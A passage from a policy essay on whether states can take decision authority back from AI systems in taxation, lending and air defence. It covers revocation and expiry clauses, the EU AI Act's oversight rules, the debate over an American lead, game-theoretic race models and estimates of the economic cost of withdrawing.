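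The trilemma suggests that A does not need a world authority to make withdrawing authority from AI practical in ordinary commerce. A's parliament could require a human decision on every household loan made in A, whether the lender is based in A or in B. A's banks would then not lose domestic customers to faster foreign rivals. Borrowers would wait longer and perhaps pay more, and B might retaliate against A's exports, but voters could weigh these drawbacks and accept them.

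A's lending rule protects its banks only at home, not when they compete for customers in B or elsewhere, so a small country that sells half its output abroad cannot shelter most of its economy this way. The problem is worse in the military case, because A cannot keep out B's missiles by law as it can B's banks. Limiting exposure is therefore a serious alternative to international institutions for services sold at home, but it is only a partial alternative for exporters and does not work for air defence.

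*America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, makes a similar argument about slowing the development of new models, rather than withdrawing systems already in use. It suggests that if Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by learning from American models, the United States could slow the whole field by slowing down alone, though the author calls this speculation. Even if the argument is right, it would not apply to withdrawal, because B's tax system would run just as fast after A had sent its own returns back to inspectors.

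### What an effective clause would contain

A right to revoke would not have helped A by itself, because A's parliament already had one. A useful clause would have to change what happens when parliament does nothing and make it easier for parliament to act.

An expiry date does the first of these. A's systems now stay in charge because nobody holds a vote. If their authority ended every five years, ministers would have to explain why the systems should stay and win a majority for keeping them. Abiri similarly wants public bodies to renew rules for AI on a schedule and to answer petitions for change. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 is an early precedent. According to Elster, it provided for a council, elected every seven years, to review the constitution and propose amendments. Renewal can become a habit, however, especially if members believe that letting the authority lapse would give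 B an advantage. A deadlocked parliament could also accidentally leave the country without air defence when the authority expires, so the clause would need to allow a short extension or specify exactly who takes over.

The new arrangement also needs people who can do the work, so the clause should reserve money for fallback capacity. Otherwise, trained inspectors with no returns to inspect will look like waste whenever a budget is set. The fallback does not always have to work like the system it replaces. The Dutch commission recommended random checks in place of profiling, and Ghebreab told the University of Amsterdam that research had found random checks at least as effective. Teachers' grades were a cruder fallback, but England could use them within days because they already existed.

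Rehearsing shutdowns would show whether the fallback works. A could give one region's tax returns to human inspectors for a month each year and record the delays, errors and costs. Parliament could then estimate the effects of withdrawal without asking the AI systems. Armies already hold exercises, and officers could approve every shot in some of them, though the armies would want to keep poor results from B.

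Finally, the clause should name the body that decides. In England, ministers and Ofqual clearly had this power and used it. The steering group that advised on SyRI projects consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The Hague District Court objected that no independent party reviewed a project as a whole before it began. The body should also have authority over a type of decision, not just a named product. The Dutch ruling removed the legal basis for SyRI but left the general provision that lets agencies share data, and similar profiling continued.

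Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The EU has postponed these duties, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

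If A's tax system met this standard, an official could reject a single assessment or stop the system altogether. This would solve much of the engineering problem. But Article 14 does not set an end date for the system's authority, provide funding for inspectors to take over, require anyone to practise working without the system, or specify which political body should decide to give it up. The system could comply fully even if nobody left in the tax office could assess a return by hand.

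Filling these gaps would put A at a financial disadvantage, because it would have to pay for both its AI systems and the people who could replace them, while B paid only for the systems. In tax collection, a rich country can probably afford the extra expense as a form of insurance. In the armed forces, spare officers and simpler equipment would compete with weapons for funds, and a government that feared B might cut these backups first.

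## The views that favour a democratic lead or continued rivalry

A state far ahead of its rivals might be able to pay for such backups, or even take some of its AI systems out of service, and still be safe. Some people in the AI industry and in Washington conclude that democracies should build up a lead over authoritarian states before they consider joint restraint. Other writers distrust shared institutions because they fear that a body able to make every state give up AI would be a worse ruler than the AI. Both groups have mostly argued about developing new models, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to systems already in use.

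### Staying far enough ahead to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the simplest version of the argument for a lead in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He agreed with opponents of AI legislation that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. He proposed using export controls to create a lead. If American companies were two years ahead, they could perhaps spend six months making their systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. He added that the plan might not work.

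Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, sets a target for American AI models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. At the time, the company estimated the lead to be at least several months. The paper gives two main reasons for wanting a larger lead. The first is that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and the best AI may remove that need. The second is that a close race would put pressure on companies to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks that talks with China about safety have the best prospects when the United States is well ahead.

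By the autumn Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, though not to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes "pacing" as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He still wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

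Amodei's reasons are about developing AI, and some apply better than others to withdrawing authority from it. The benefits of AI count against closing A's tax system just as they count against halting research. His point about authoritarian states matters only in fields where B gains from A's withdrawal. His confidence that AI can be made safe does not address the objection of A's citizens to tax demands that no official can explain, because people may want to take authority back even from a perfectly safe system.

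### The US government's reasons

President Trump also wants a lead, but he treats it as a reason to avoid restraint. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace. He argued that winning would help deal with the risks, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for some guardrails but called losing America's edge over China a national security threat. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump went further and dismissed the industry's warnings as "a hoax".

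Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI at the United Nations on 22 September, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that worries about control were no reason to pause development or set up new global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı reported that Kratsios wanted countries to make their own rules instead.

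On 26 September, Trump explained why he did not want to work with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he added that governing AI with President Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He kept to this position even though his summit with Xi had made some progress on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) noted in early October.

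Everyone in this dispute stands to gain from the position they take. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells AI, has told prospective investors of a path to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars. Tighter export controls and penalties for copying American models would hold back its Chinese competitors, and faster adoption would bring it customers. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hobble newer rivals, and pointed out that AI companies face huge liability claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. According to Basu, Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and expects the technology to drive the economy. Jensen Huang, who dismisses the risks as overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down.

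Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used the story of a race with China to promote policies they already wanted, such as military partnerships and lighter regulation. That is a good reason to ask for evidence of such a race, but the claim can be true even if the companies profit from it.

### Whether a lead can pay for withdrawal

A lead helps only if the leader is willing to use the time it provides. Anthropic expects a large American lead to make agreement with China more likely, whereas Trump cites the lead America already has as a reason to refuse one. He could change his mind, or another president could take a different view. But the argument includes no standard for how large a lead is enough, and a government with a 12-month lead can always find reasons to want a 24-month one.

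The argument also relies on the leader being accountable to its people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, reported by KSL, 55 per cent of Americans said it would be good to slow the development of AI, which their government was refusing to do at the time. Polls don't bind governments, and democracies often go against majority opinion for a while. But the argument requires voters to be able to make a government use its lead to slow down, and competition with China gives ministers a standing reason to delay.

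A lead would give even a willing state less room to withdraw authority from AI than to slow AI development. Suppose state A's air defence system decides whether to fire in one second, state B's older system takes three, and a human officer takes a minute. If A stops improving its software for six months, it probably stays ahead of B. If A gives the decision back to its officers, it goes from two seconds faster than B to 57 seconds slower, because its lead in software doesn't make its officers any quicker than B's.

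A lead may help in other ways. Country A could use the wealth it had earned from AI to buy more interceptors, or let its software advise the officers without firing. Withdrawal is easier in taxation, because a richer country can tolerate slower assessments. A lead therefore becomes less useful as the risk to A of withdrawing increases, and it is least useful in air defence.

Pursuing a lead may also make withdrawal harder. Anthropic counts the adoption of AI in business and the public sector as one of four fronts in the competition with China, alongside the quality of models, sales abroad and political stability. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster, and urges democracies to speed up their own adoption. A government that took this advice would go through the stages of dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, with a patriotic reason for each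 step. On the day Trump refused to govern AI with Xi, he launched America.gov, which Basu calls an AI-powered front door to federal services.

As supporters of a lead can point out, a country can adopt AI widely without giving it authority. But if countries compete on adoption, one that keeps officials involved in decisions scores worse than one that doesn't. A policy for staying ahead would need to measure fallback capacity as well as adoption. Anthropic's recommendations instead concern chips, copied models and exports.

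Another weakness of the argument is that only one side can lead. If A is far enough ahead of B to withdraw authority from AI safely, B is too far behind to do the same. B may well respond to A's lead by handing more decisions to AI. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that unnamed powers were seeking "digital hegemony", so Beijing is unlikely to see an American lead as protection for everyone. The argument is stronger for America's allies, whom its lead might protect, but they would then depend on Washington to decide when to use that lead to withdraw authority from AI.

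### Rivalry as a protection against tyranny

Bryan Caplan made the best-known case against a world authority in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter on the danger of a totalitarian regime that never ends. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China moved away from totalitarian rule under leaders who had lost faith in it. Caplan thinks freer and richer countries helped destroy that faith by showing even the rulers that another system worked better. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours to defeat it or to show its rulers a better system. He therefore regards political unification as a serious risk in itself, and warns that fear of other global disasters could become the excuse for it.

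Caplan's worry extends easily to withdrawing authority from AI, though he was not writing about that. A body that could make every state take AI out of its armed forces would need to inspect military bases and punish governments that refused. If it kept AI for its own inspections, it might soon be the only organisation with such systems. A's parliament would no longer depend on software, but it would have accepted a ruler that no state could resist.

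Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a similar concern in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where he distrusts proposals to put the most advanced AI in the hands of one organisation, even an international one. In his informal polls on social media, majorities preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by any single group. Buterin wants people to concentrate on technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against disease, so that they can be safe without a powerful central protector.

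Both men have commitments that fit their conclusions. Caplan is a libertarian who favours a much smaller state, and Buterin became known for a network designed to run without a central operator.

If better defences meant that B could do little damage to A even with faster weapons, A could withdraw its own military AI without asking B or anyone else. But some defences work only because software makes the decisions. A's air defence system, for example, is purely defensive, and it is the system parliament would find hardest to give up.

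People can want power spread out and still support international institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) recommend distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between countries. They want to prevent a concentration of power that would be hard to reverse, and they propose new institutions to help do so. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likewise told the Security Council that the power of AI should not end up in one company or country. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's hope for a long American lead, unless the United States shares its advantage with other democracies.

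Rivalry protects freedom less well if it makes all the rivals alike. On Caplan's account, people under a bad system benefit from seeing a neighbour with a better one. But if every state keeps AI in charge of taxes and defence because the others do, citizens of any one state would have no example of a country where people had taken those decisions back, and no evidence of how well that worked. The safeguard depends on some states being able to differ from the rest, and competition over AI may prevent that.

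### An authority that nobody could dismiss

Suppose A and B nevertheless set up a council to make sure that both keep AI out of air defence, with the power to inspect any base and shut down any computer there. If A may dismiss the inspectors whenever it likes, B has little reason to rely on them. But if A may not, its parliament has given the council the kind of authority that it regretted giving to the AI. A second council to supervise the first would raise the same difficulty. Anyone who holds that AI's authority must be revocable seems bound to hold that the authority of the institution guaranteeing this must be revocable too.

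A legal right to leave would only partly solve this. If B would put its software back in charge as soon as A left, A might stay in a council it had come to hate. The council's authority, like that of the AI systems before it, would then be legally revocable but too damaging to revoke in practice.

The regress has an end, however, because states can share the power to revoke. A and B could dissolve the council together, much as shareholders can remove a board that no single shareholder controls. The council would also depend on its members for money, staff and access to bases, so they could stop it from working by agreeing to withhold these. This would do little to help A if B had captured the council and wanted to keep it as it was. In a council with many members, a country that was regularly outvoted would have the same problem.

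A narrow mandate reduces the harm a captured council could do. Inspectors might be allowed to look and report, but not to shut anything down or punish anyone, which would leave each government to decide how to respond. The council would still learn military secrets, but it could not rule anyone. Enforcement would be weaker, however, because reporting that a state is cheating does not stop it from cheating.

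In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggests a stronger mechanism with a similarly narrow purpose. Large-scale AI hardware could carry a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies sign an approval every week. He would turn to this only if milder measures such as liability rules were not enough. The approval would cover all such hardware or none, so the bodies could not switch off one country and spare another, which removes the most obvious way to abuse the power. But because all three must sign, any one of them could threaten to stop everybody's machines, including those in hospitals, unless it got what it wanted. A also could not use the scheme to take back air defence while leaving AI in its ports.

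Exit clauses protect members against a council that exceeds its mandate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. But an exit clause gives other states less warning when the AI is easier to bring back. In air defence it might give very little, because a state that has kept its old software could overnight restore its authority to fire, whereas building a bomb usually takes much longer.

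An expiry date in A's own law returns decisions to people, but one in a treaty can return them to AI. If a treaty to keep AI out of air defence lapses because A and B cannot agree to renew it, each is free to put the AI back. The expiry date that limits the council's power therefore also puts the withdrawal at risk each time the treaty is due for renewal. A and B could reduce this risk by letting the council's powers expire while their promises to each other continued, though they would then have to check each other's compliance themselves.

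States A and B might do without a council from the start. Each could promise to keep officers in charge of air defence for as long as the other did. Each would send its own inspectors to the other's bases, and could return control to AI if it caught the other cheating. Such conditional commitments create no new ruler who might later have to be dismissed, and both parliaments keep the final decision.

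The threat to resume answers the fear of world government well when there are two states. With twenty, if one cheats, the other nineteen must either tolerate it or abandon a restraint that most of them are still keeping. Even with two, the threat deters cheating only if each state values the other's restraint more than the head start it could gain before it was caught.

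## When withdrawal is a collective-action problem

Whether A and B need to promise each other anything depends on what each would gain by being the only state to keep its AI systems, and what each would lose by being the only state to give them up. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the problem changes with these payoffs.

Two states, A and B, each either keep AI in charge of some field or withdraw its authority. Keeping AI in charge brings a state a benefit *g*, such as quicker decisions, and an expected harm *h*, such as wrongful tax demands. It also causes a spillover harm *s* to the other state, whether or not that state withdraws. For example, A's air defence system might shoot down an airliner from B even if B has given up its own system. A state that keeps AI while its rival withdraws gains *a* in position. A state that withdraws while its rival keeps AI suffers a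 relative loss *r*.

Each state's payoff is set at 0 if both withdraw. If both keep AI, each gets g − h − s. If only one keeps it, that state gets g − h + a and the one that withdraws gets −s − r.

The difference h − g is the net harm that AI authority does to the state using it, leaving rivals aside. If B withdraws, A gets g − h + a by keeping its systems and 0 by withdrawing, so A does better by keeping them only if a is greater than h − g. If B keeps its systems, A gets g − h − s by keeping its own and −s − r by withdrawing. The spillover harm s is the same either way, so A does better by keeping its systems only if r is greater than h − g.

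### Four games from one set of payoffs

Let g = 4, h = 6 and s = 3, so that the net harm is 2. Each state then gets 0 if both withdraw and −5 if both keep AI. The other payoffs depend on a and r:

| a | r | Keeping alone | Withdrawing alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 | Withdrawing is always best |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | −8 | Assurance game |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −4 | Chicken |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |

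When a and r are both 1, A does better by withdrawing, whatever B does. It gets 0 instead of −1 if B withdraws, and −4 instead of −5 if B does not. So A doesn't need a treaty, and a clause in its own law can be enough. If A's parliament still leaves the systems in charge, the obstacle to withdrawal is domestic.

Raising r to 5 produces an assurance game, in which A does best to copy B. Withdrawing gives A 0 if B also withdraws and −8 if B does not, while keeping gives it −1 or −5. Withdrawing therefore has the higher expected payoff once A thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to withdraw, and inspections could give A that confidence.

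If a is 5 and r is only 1, the states are playing chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A wants to keep its systems if B withdraws, and to withdraw if B does not. In the stable outcome, one state withdraws and gets −4 while the other keeps its systems and gets 3. Each state therefore has a perverse incentive to make itself unable to withdraw, because its rival must then do so. A could, for example, close its training college for tax inspectors and make sure B knew. A clause requiring A to withdraw would instead let B safely keep its systems.

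With both at 5, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each gets −5 when both could have had 0. A penalty of slightly more than 3 for any state that kept its systems would make withdrawing the best choice for each state, whatever the other did.

This last game is a prisoner's dilemma only if g is less than h + s. If g were 10, each state would get 1 when both kept AI, and neither would want joint withdrawal. Game theorists call this deadlock, which is not a collective-action problem.

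The other three games can arise only if AI authority does more harm than good to the state using it. Otherwise, any gain or loss of position is enough to make keeping that authority the best choice. People who disagree about which game A and B are playing may therefore disagree about whether the tax system is good for A.

The assurance game also requires r to be larger than a, so each state must have more to lose by falling behind than to gain by getting ahead. This may be true of a government that mainly wants to be left alone. If A gains exactly what B loses from a change in position, a equals r and the model allows neither an assurance game nor chicken.

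### Ruin and futility

Ministers who say that A cannot withdraw alone may mean that withdrawal would ruin the country (a large r in the model), or that it would be futile because B's systems would go on doing harm (a large s).

If the problem is ruin, A can address it without B. It can rebuild its fallback capacity, require human decisions from foreign lenders as well as domestic ones, or find allies to protect it during the transition. Joint withdrawal would remove the relative loss, but less demanding measures may reduce it enough to avoid ruin.

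None of these measures helps with futility, because the harm comes from B. A has to change B's conduct, obtain compensation or find ways to shield itself. But a large spillover harm is not by itself a reason for A to keep its own systems. Suppose a and r are both 1 again, and s rises from 3 to 30. A now gets −31 if it withdraws alone and −32 if it does not, so withdrawal is still the better choice even though most of the damage remains.

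Spillover harm can trap both states even if neither cares about getting ahead. Let g = 7, h = 6 and s = 3, with a and r both at 0. Each state gains 1 by keeping AI whatever the other does, but when both do so, each ends up at −2. Protecting A from being overtaken would not help, because neither state is overtaking the other, but making each state pay for the harm it does to the other would solve the problem.

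The model assumes that harms add up, as they do with wrongful tax demands. That assumption fails for a single catastrophe that any one system could cause. If B's system is likely to cause it anyway, A gains little safety by giving up its own system and loses the benefits in the meantime. In that case, the futility of withdrawing alone is a reason for A to keep its AI.

### Which game the AI race resembles

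Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reviewed earlier work on collective-action problems in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They mainly distinguish situations in which individual and collective interests diverge, as in a prisoner's dilemma, from those in which these interests converge, as when firms want a common technical platform. They also ask whether anyone can be shut out of a benefit, whether one party's use leaves less for others, and whether the result depends on one actor or several. They conclude that regulation, markets and voluntary organisation can all help, but that none is likely to solve every such problem.

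Almost all the formal models concern the race to build more powerful AI rather than the withdrawal of authority from systems in use. They still help show what people disagree about when they argue over which game best describes the situation.

In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, because all might be safer if they slowed down together, but any that slowed alone risked defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well. It shows that r is large, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a to be large. To establish that, one would have to know whether a company would still race after all its competitors had slowed down, but the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* spoke only about the danger of slowing alone.

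*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows how either game can result. Two countries each choose between a normal and a hurried pace of development, and exactly one of them reaches artificial general intelligence first. Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 40, and that hurrying alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. Hurrying is then worth 12, which is 20 per cent of the 60-point difference between first and second. If the shared loss from hurrying is less than 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, they are in an assurance game, which the report calls a coordination game.

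In the RAND model, holding back alone is never worthwhile, however great the harm from haste. This follows from the assumption that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either one hurries. A country that holds back alone therefore gives up its chance of winning without reducing the harm it suffers. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if two hurried projects were more dangerous than one. For an AI tax system the assumption is plainly wrong, since A's citizens stop receiving its wrongful demands as soon as A withdraws.

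*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model to answer two writers who think the race is inescapable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any arms control deal to be unstable because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argues that the parties could deter one another only if the chance of losing control of AI were well above 50 per cent. In the post's model, the severity of the disaster matters as well as its probability. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent chance is enough.

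According to the post, the horror of losing to a rival also never turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true in the invented model, because r doesn't affect what A does once B withdraws. But a higher r means A needs more confidence in B. With a at 1, raising r from 5 to 20 raises the required confidence from 75 to about 95 per cent. Ash could accept the name "assurance game" and still doubt that any two hostile states will trust each other that much.

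*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If those assumptions hold, a rival that saw itself losing might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and racing would make that more likely. Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

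Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, or assurance game, and would race only out of fear of each other, though that fear can be enough to make them race. In their example, the United States thinks a superintelligence project has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, but sees a 20 per cent chance that China will otherwise build a superintelligence. They predict that the United States would go ahead with the project.

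They also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. This holds only to the extent that a state can escape the danger through its own restraint. In the invented assurance game, raising the spillover harm from 3 to 30 makes it disastrous for both states to keep AI, but A still needs to be 75 per cent confident that B will withdraw, because A suffers B's spillover harm whether or not A withdraws. A can avoid the harm its own AI does to it by withdrawing, and raising that harm from 6 to 6.5 lowers the confidence it needs to about 63 per cent.

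The argument applies only partly to withdrawing authority. It depends on the technology being dangerous to whoever gets it first, which may be true of superintelligence but is hardly true of software that schedules fuel deliveries. The worry about power at home applies better, since officials who control AI policing may threaten their own citizens whatever other states do. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI will be in use throughout society. That description fits many of the systems from which A would have to withdraw authority.

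In other models, pausing alone is rational in more cases. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable states when the winner gets all the value and there is little technical uncertainty. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other does not. Between these values, they are in an assurance game. If the loser gets 30 per cent of the value, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

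When the states are unequal, the leader in this model may pause while the laggard races to catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see a similar danger in automating nuclear decisions, which might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They want the United States to make AI safer both on its own and with others. Doing both makes sense if the danger comes partly from a country's own systems and partly from its rival's.

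### What knowing about a rival does

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the race to build AI, with a surprising result about information. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest skill minus care builds the first AI, and its level of care is the probability that it avoids disaster.

In one case, two teams each regard a rival's success as no better than disaster. Their skill levels are drawn at random between 0 and 2, and their care can range from 0 to 1. The model's formulas give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. With full information, a leader that sees a rival close behind takes less care in order to stay ahead. In the model, it is always safest for neither team to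 know any skill levels, but when the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own skill.

This result need not count against letting rivals inspect each other, because knowing how capable B is differs from knowing whether B has withdrawn. A might be less willing to give up its air defence software if it learned that B's was almost as good, but learning that B's officers were back in charge would give A the evidence that an assurance game requires. The teams in the model also choose only once, so none of them can respond to what another does.

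*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and change speed over time. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and a disaster ends the profits of both. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can happen in between. Secrecy does harm in this model because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

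### What two-player models leave out

More rivals usually make restraint harder. In the Armstrong model, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60 per cent when nobody knows anyone's skill. Trust also becomes harder to establish. If A faces 19 rivals, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of withdrawing, the chance that all of them withdraw is only about 38 per cent. This matters less if most of the rivals are too weak or too distant to threaten A.

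The models also treat a state as having a single set of interests. The firm that supplies A's tax software and the ministry that runs it might share the whole benefit of 4 while bearing only 1 of the 6 units of harm. They would want to keep the system in every row of the table, including the one in which the country as a whole should withdraw regardless of B. They would also have reason to exaggerate the relative loss. Axios reported in July 2026 that AI was tied to roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market, so many ordinary investors might also oppose a government that withdrew authority from AI. Roussel and colleagues list domestic politics among their model's omissions, noting that a party facing an election may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest.

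Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if there is no known last round, because each side can threaten to retaliate. If the last round is known, neither side has a reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Suppose A and B agree to withdraw in the prisoner's dilemma from the table, and each will go back to AI for good if it catches the other cheating. If A cheats, it gains 3 for a year and then gets −5 every year after that. A gains from cheating overall only if it cares less than 37.5 per cent as much about each year as about the one before. If B takes three years to notice, that threshold rises to about 72 per cent, so a moderately impatient government might be tempted.

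People seem to respond to what their rivals have just done. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves increased a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference, but participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. There was weaker evidence that falling behind had a similar effect. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the players' risks fell only on themselves. If governments behave the same way, a promise to match a rival's restraint could work well, but a single lapse could quickly lead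 others to abandon restraint too.

Abraham and colleagues point out that the race to build AGI ends once one side succeeds. A and B, however, can reconsider an AI's authority over taxes or lending every year. That makes withdrawal better suited to cooperation than the race these models describe, except in fields where a single year's advantage could be decisive. If B could win a war during a year when it alone had automated air defence, A would have no later round in which to retaliate.

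## What withdrawing alone costs an economy

The games above used invented numbers for A's relative loss when it withdraws and B does not. For a whole economy, growth rates give a rough estimate of this loss. Suppose A and B start with economies of equal size. A takes authority back from its AI systems and grows by 2 per cent a year, while B leaves authority with its systems and grows faster.

| B's yearly growth | B's economy after ten years, as a multiple of A's | Time until B's economy is twice the size of A's |
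|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 1.01 | about 700 years |
| 10% | 2.1 | about 9 years |
| 30% | 11.3 | just under 3 years |

If B's economy grew by 2.1 per cent a year, hardly anyone in A would notice the difference. At 10 per cent, B could spend twice as much as A on its army after a decade without spending a larger share of its income. At 30 per cent, it could do so in less time than most parliamentary terms last.

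Economists and AI researchers disagree about which growth rate is realistic. But their estimates cover all uses of AI, and withdrawing authority means giving up only some of them. A's tax software could still flag suspicious returns for an inspector to judge, and A would then lose only what it had gained by letting the software decide. The estimates don't separate gains of that kind from the gains from AI's other uses, so they probably overstate what A would lose at first, while its people can still do the work.

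### A loss of about 1 per cent

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, makes the best-known case for a small effect. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), he multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. He starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20 per cent of work in the United States, weighted by wages. Firms could profitably use it for 23 per cent of that work, or 4.6 per cent of all work. Two early experiments suggest that AI cuts labour costs by about 27 per cent. Labour is only part of the cost of most tasks, so Acemoglu puts the average saving on the affected work at 14.4 per cent.

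Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent. This is Acemoglu's upper estimate of how much AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Firms would also invest more, so GDP would rise by between 0.93 and 1.56 per cent. He thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments used tasks with a clear measure of success. It will be harder for AI to learn work that depends on context, such as deciding whether a family in trouble should get more time to pay its taxes. Allowing for such work, he lowers the GDP gain to at most 0.90 per cent.

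If he is right, giving up AI altogether would leave A about 1 per cent poorer than B after a decade, or roughly half a year's normal growth. The same method gives the cost of withdrawal in a single field. Suppose that tax collection and household lending take up 1 per cent of A's economy when people run them, and that AI does the work at half the cost. Giving these decisions back to people would lower A's GDP by about half a per cent in every later year, but the gap would not widen. The calculation leaves out lending business that moves to B, which could cost A more than the lost efficiency.

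GDP may also be a poor guide to whether people in A are worse off. Acemoglu points out that some new uses of AI, such as manipulative advertising and cyberattacks, add to measured output while doing harm. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI appears to raise GDP by 2 per cent while reducing welfare by 0.72 per cent. A country that avoided these uses could fall behind in GDP and still be better off. But if B taxed the harmful industries and spent the money on weapons, A could still become less secure.

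Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate since. In June 2026 he put the productivity gain at about 0.55 per cent over the decade and the GDP gain at 1 to 1.5 per cent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. The following month he published an essay comparing AI with speech recognition. According to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 per cent accurate in 1997, but consumers got almost no benefit from the technology for two decades because of company takeovers, poor marketing choices and incompatible products.

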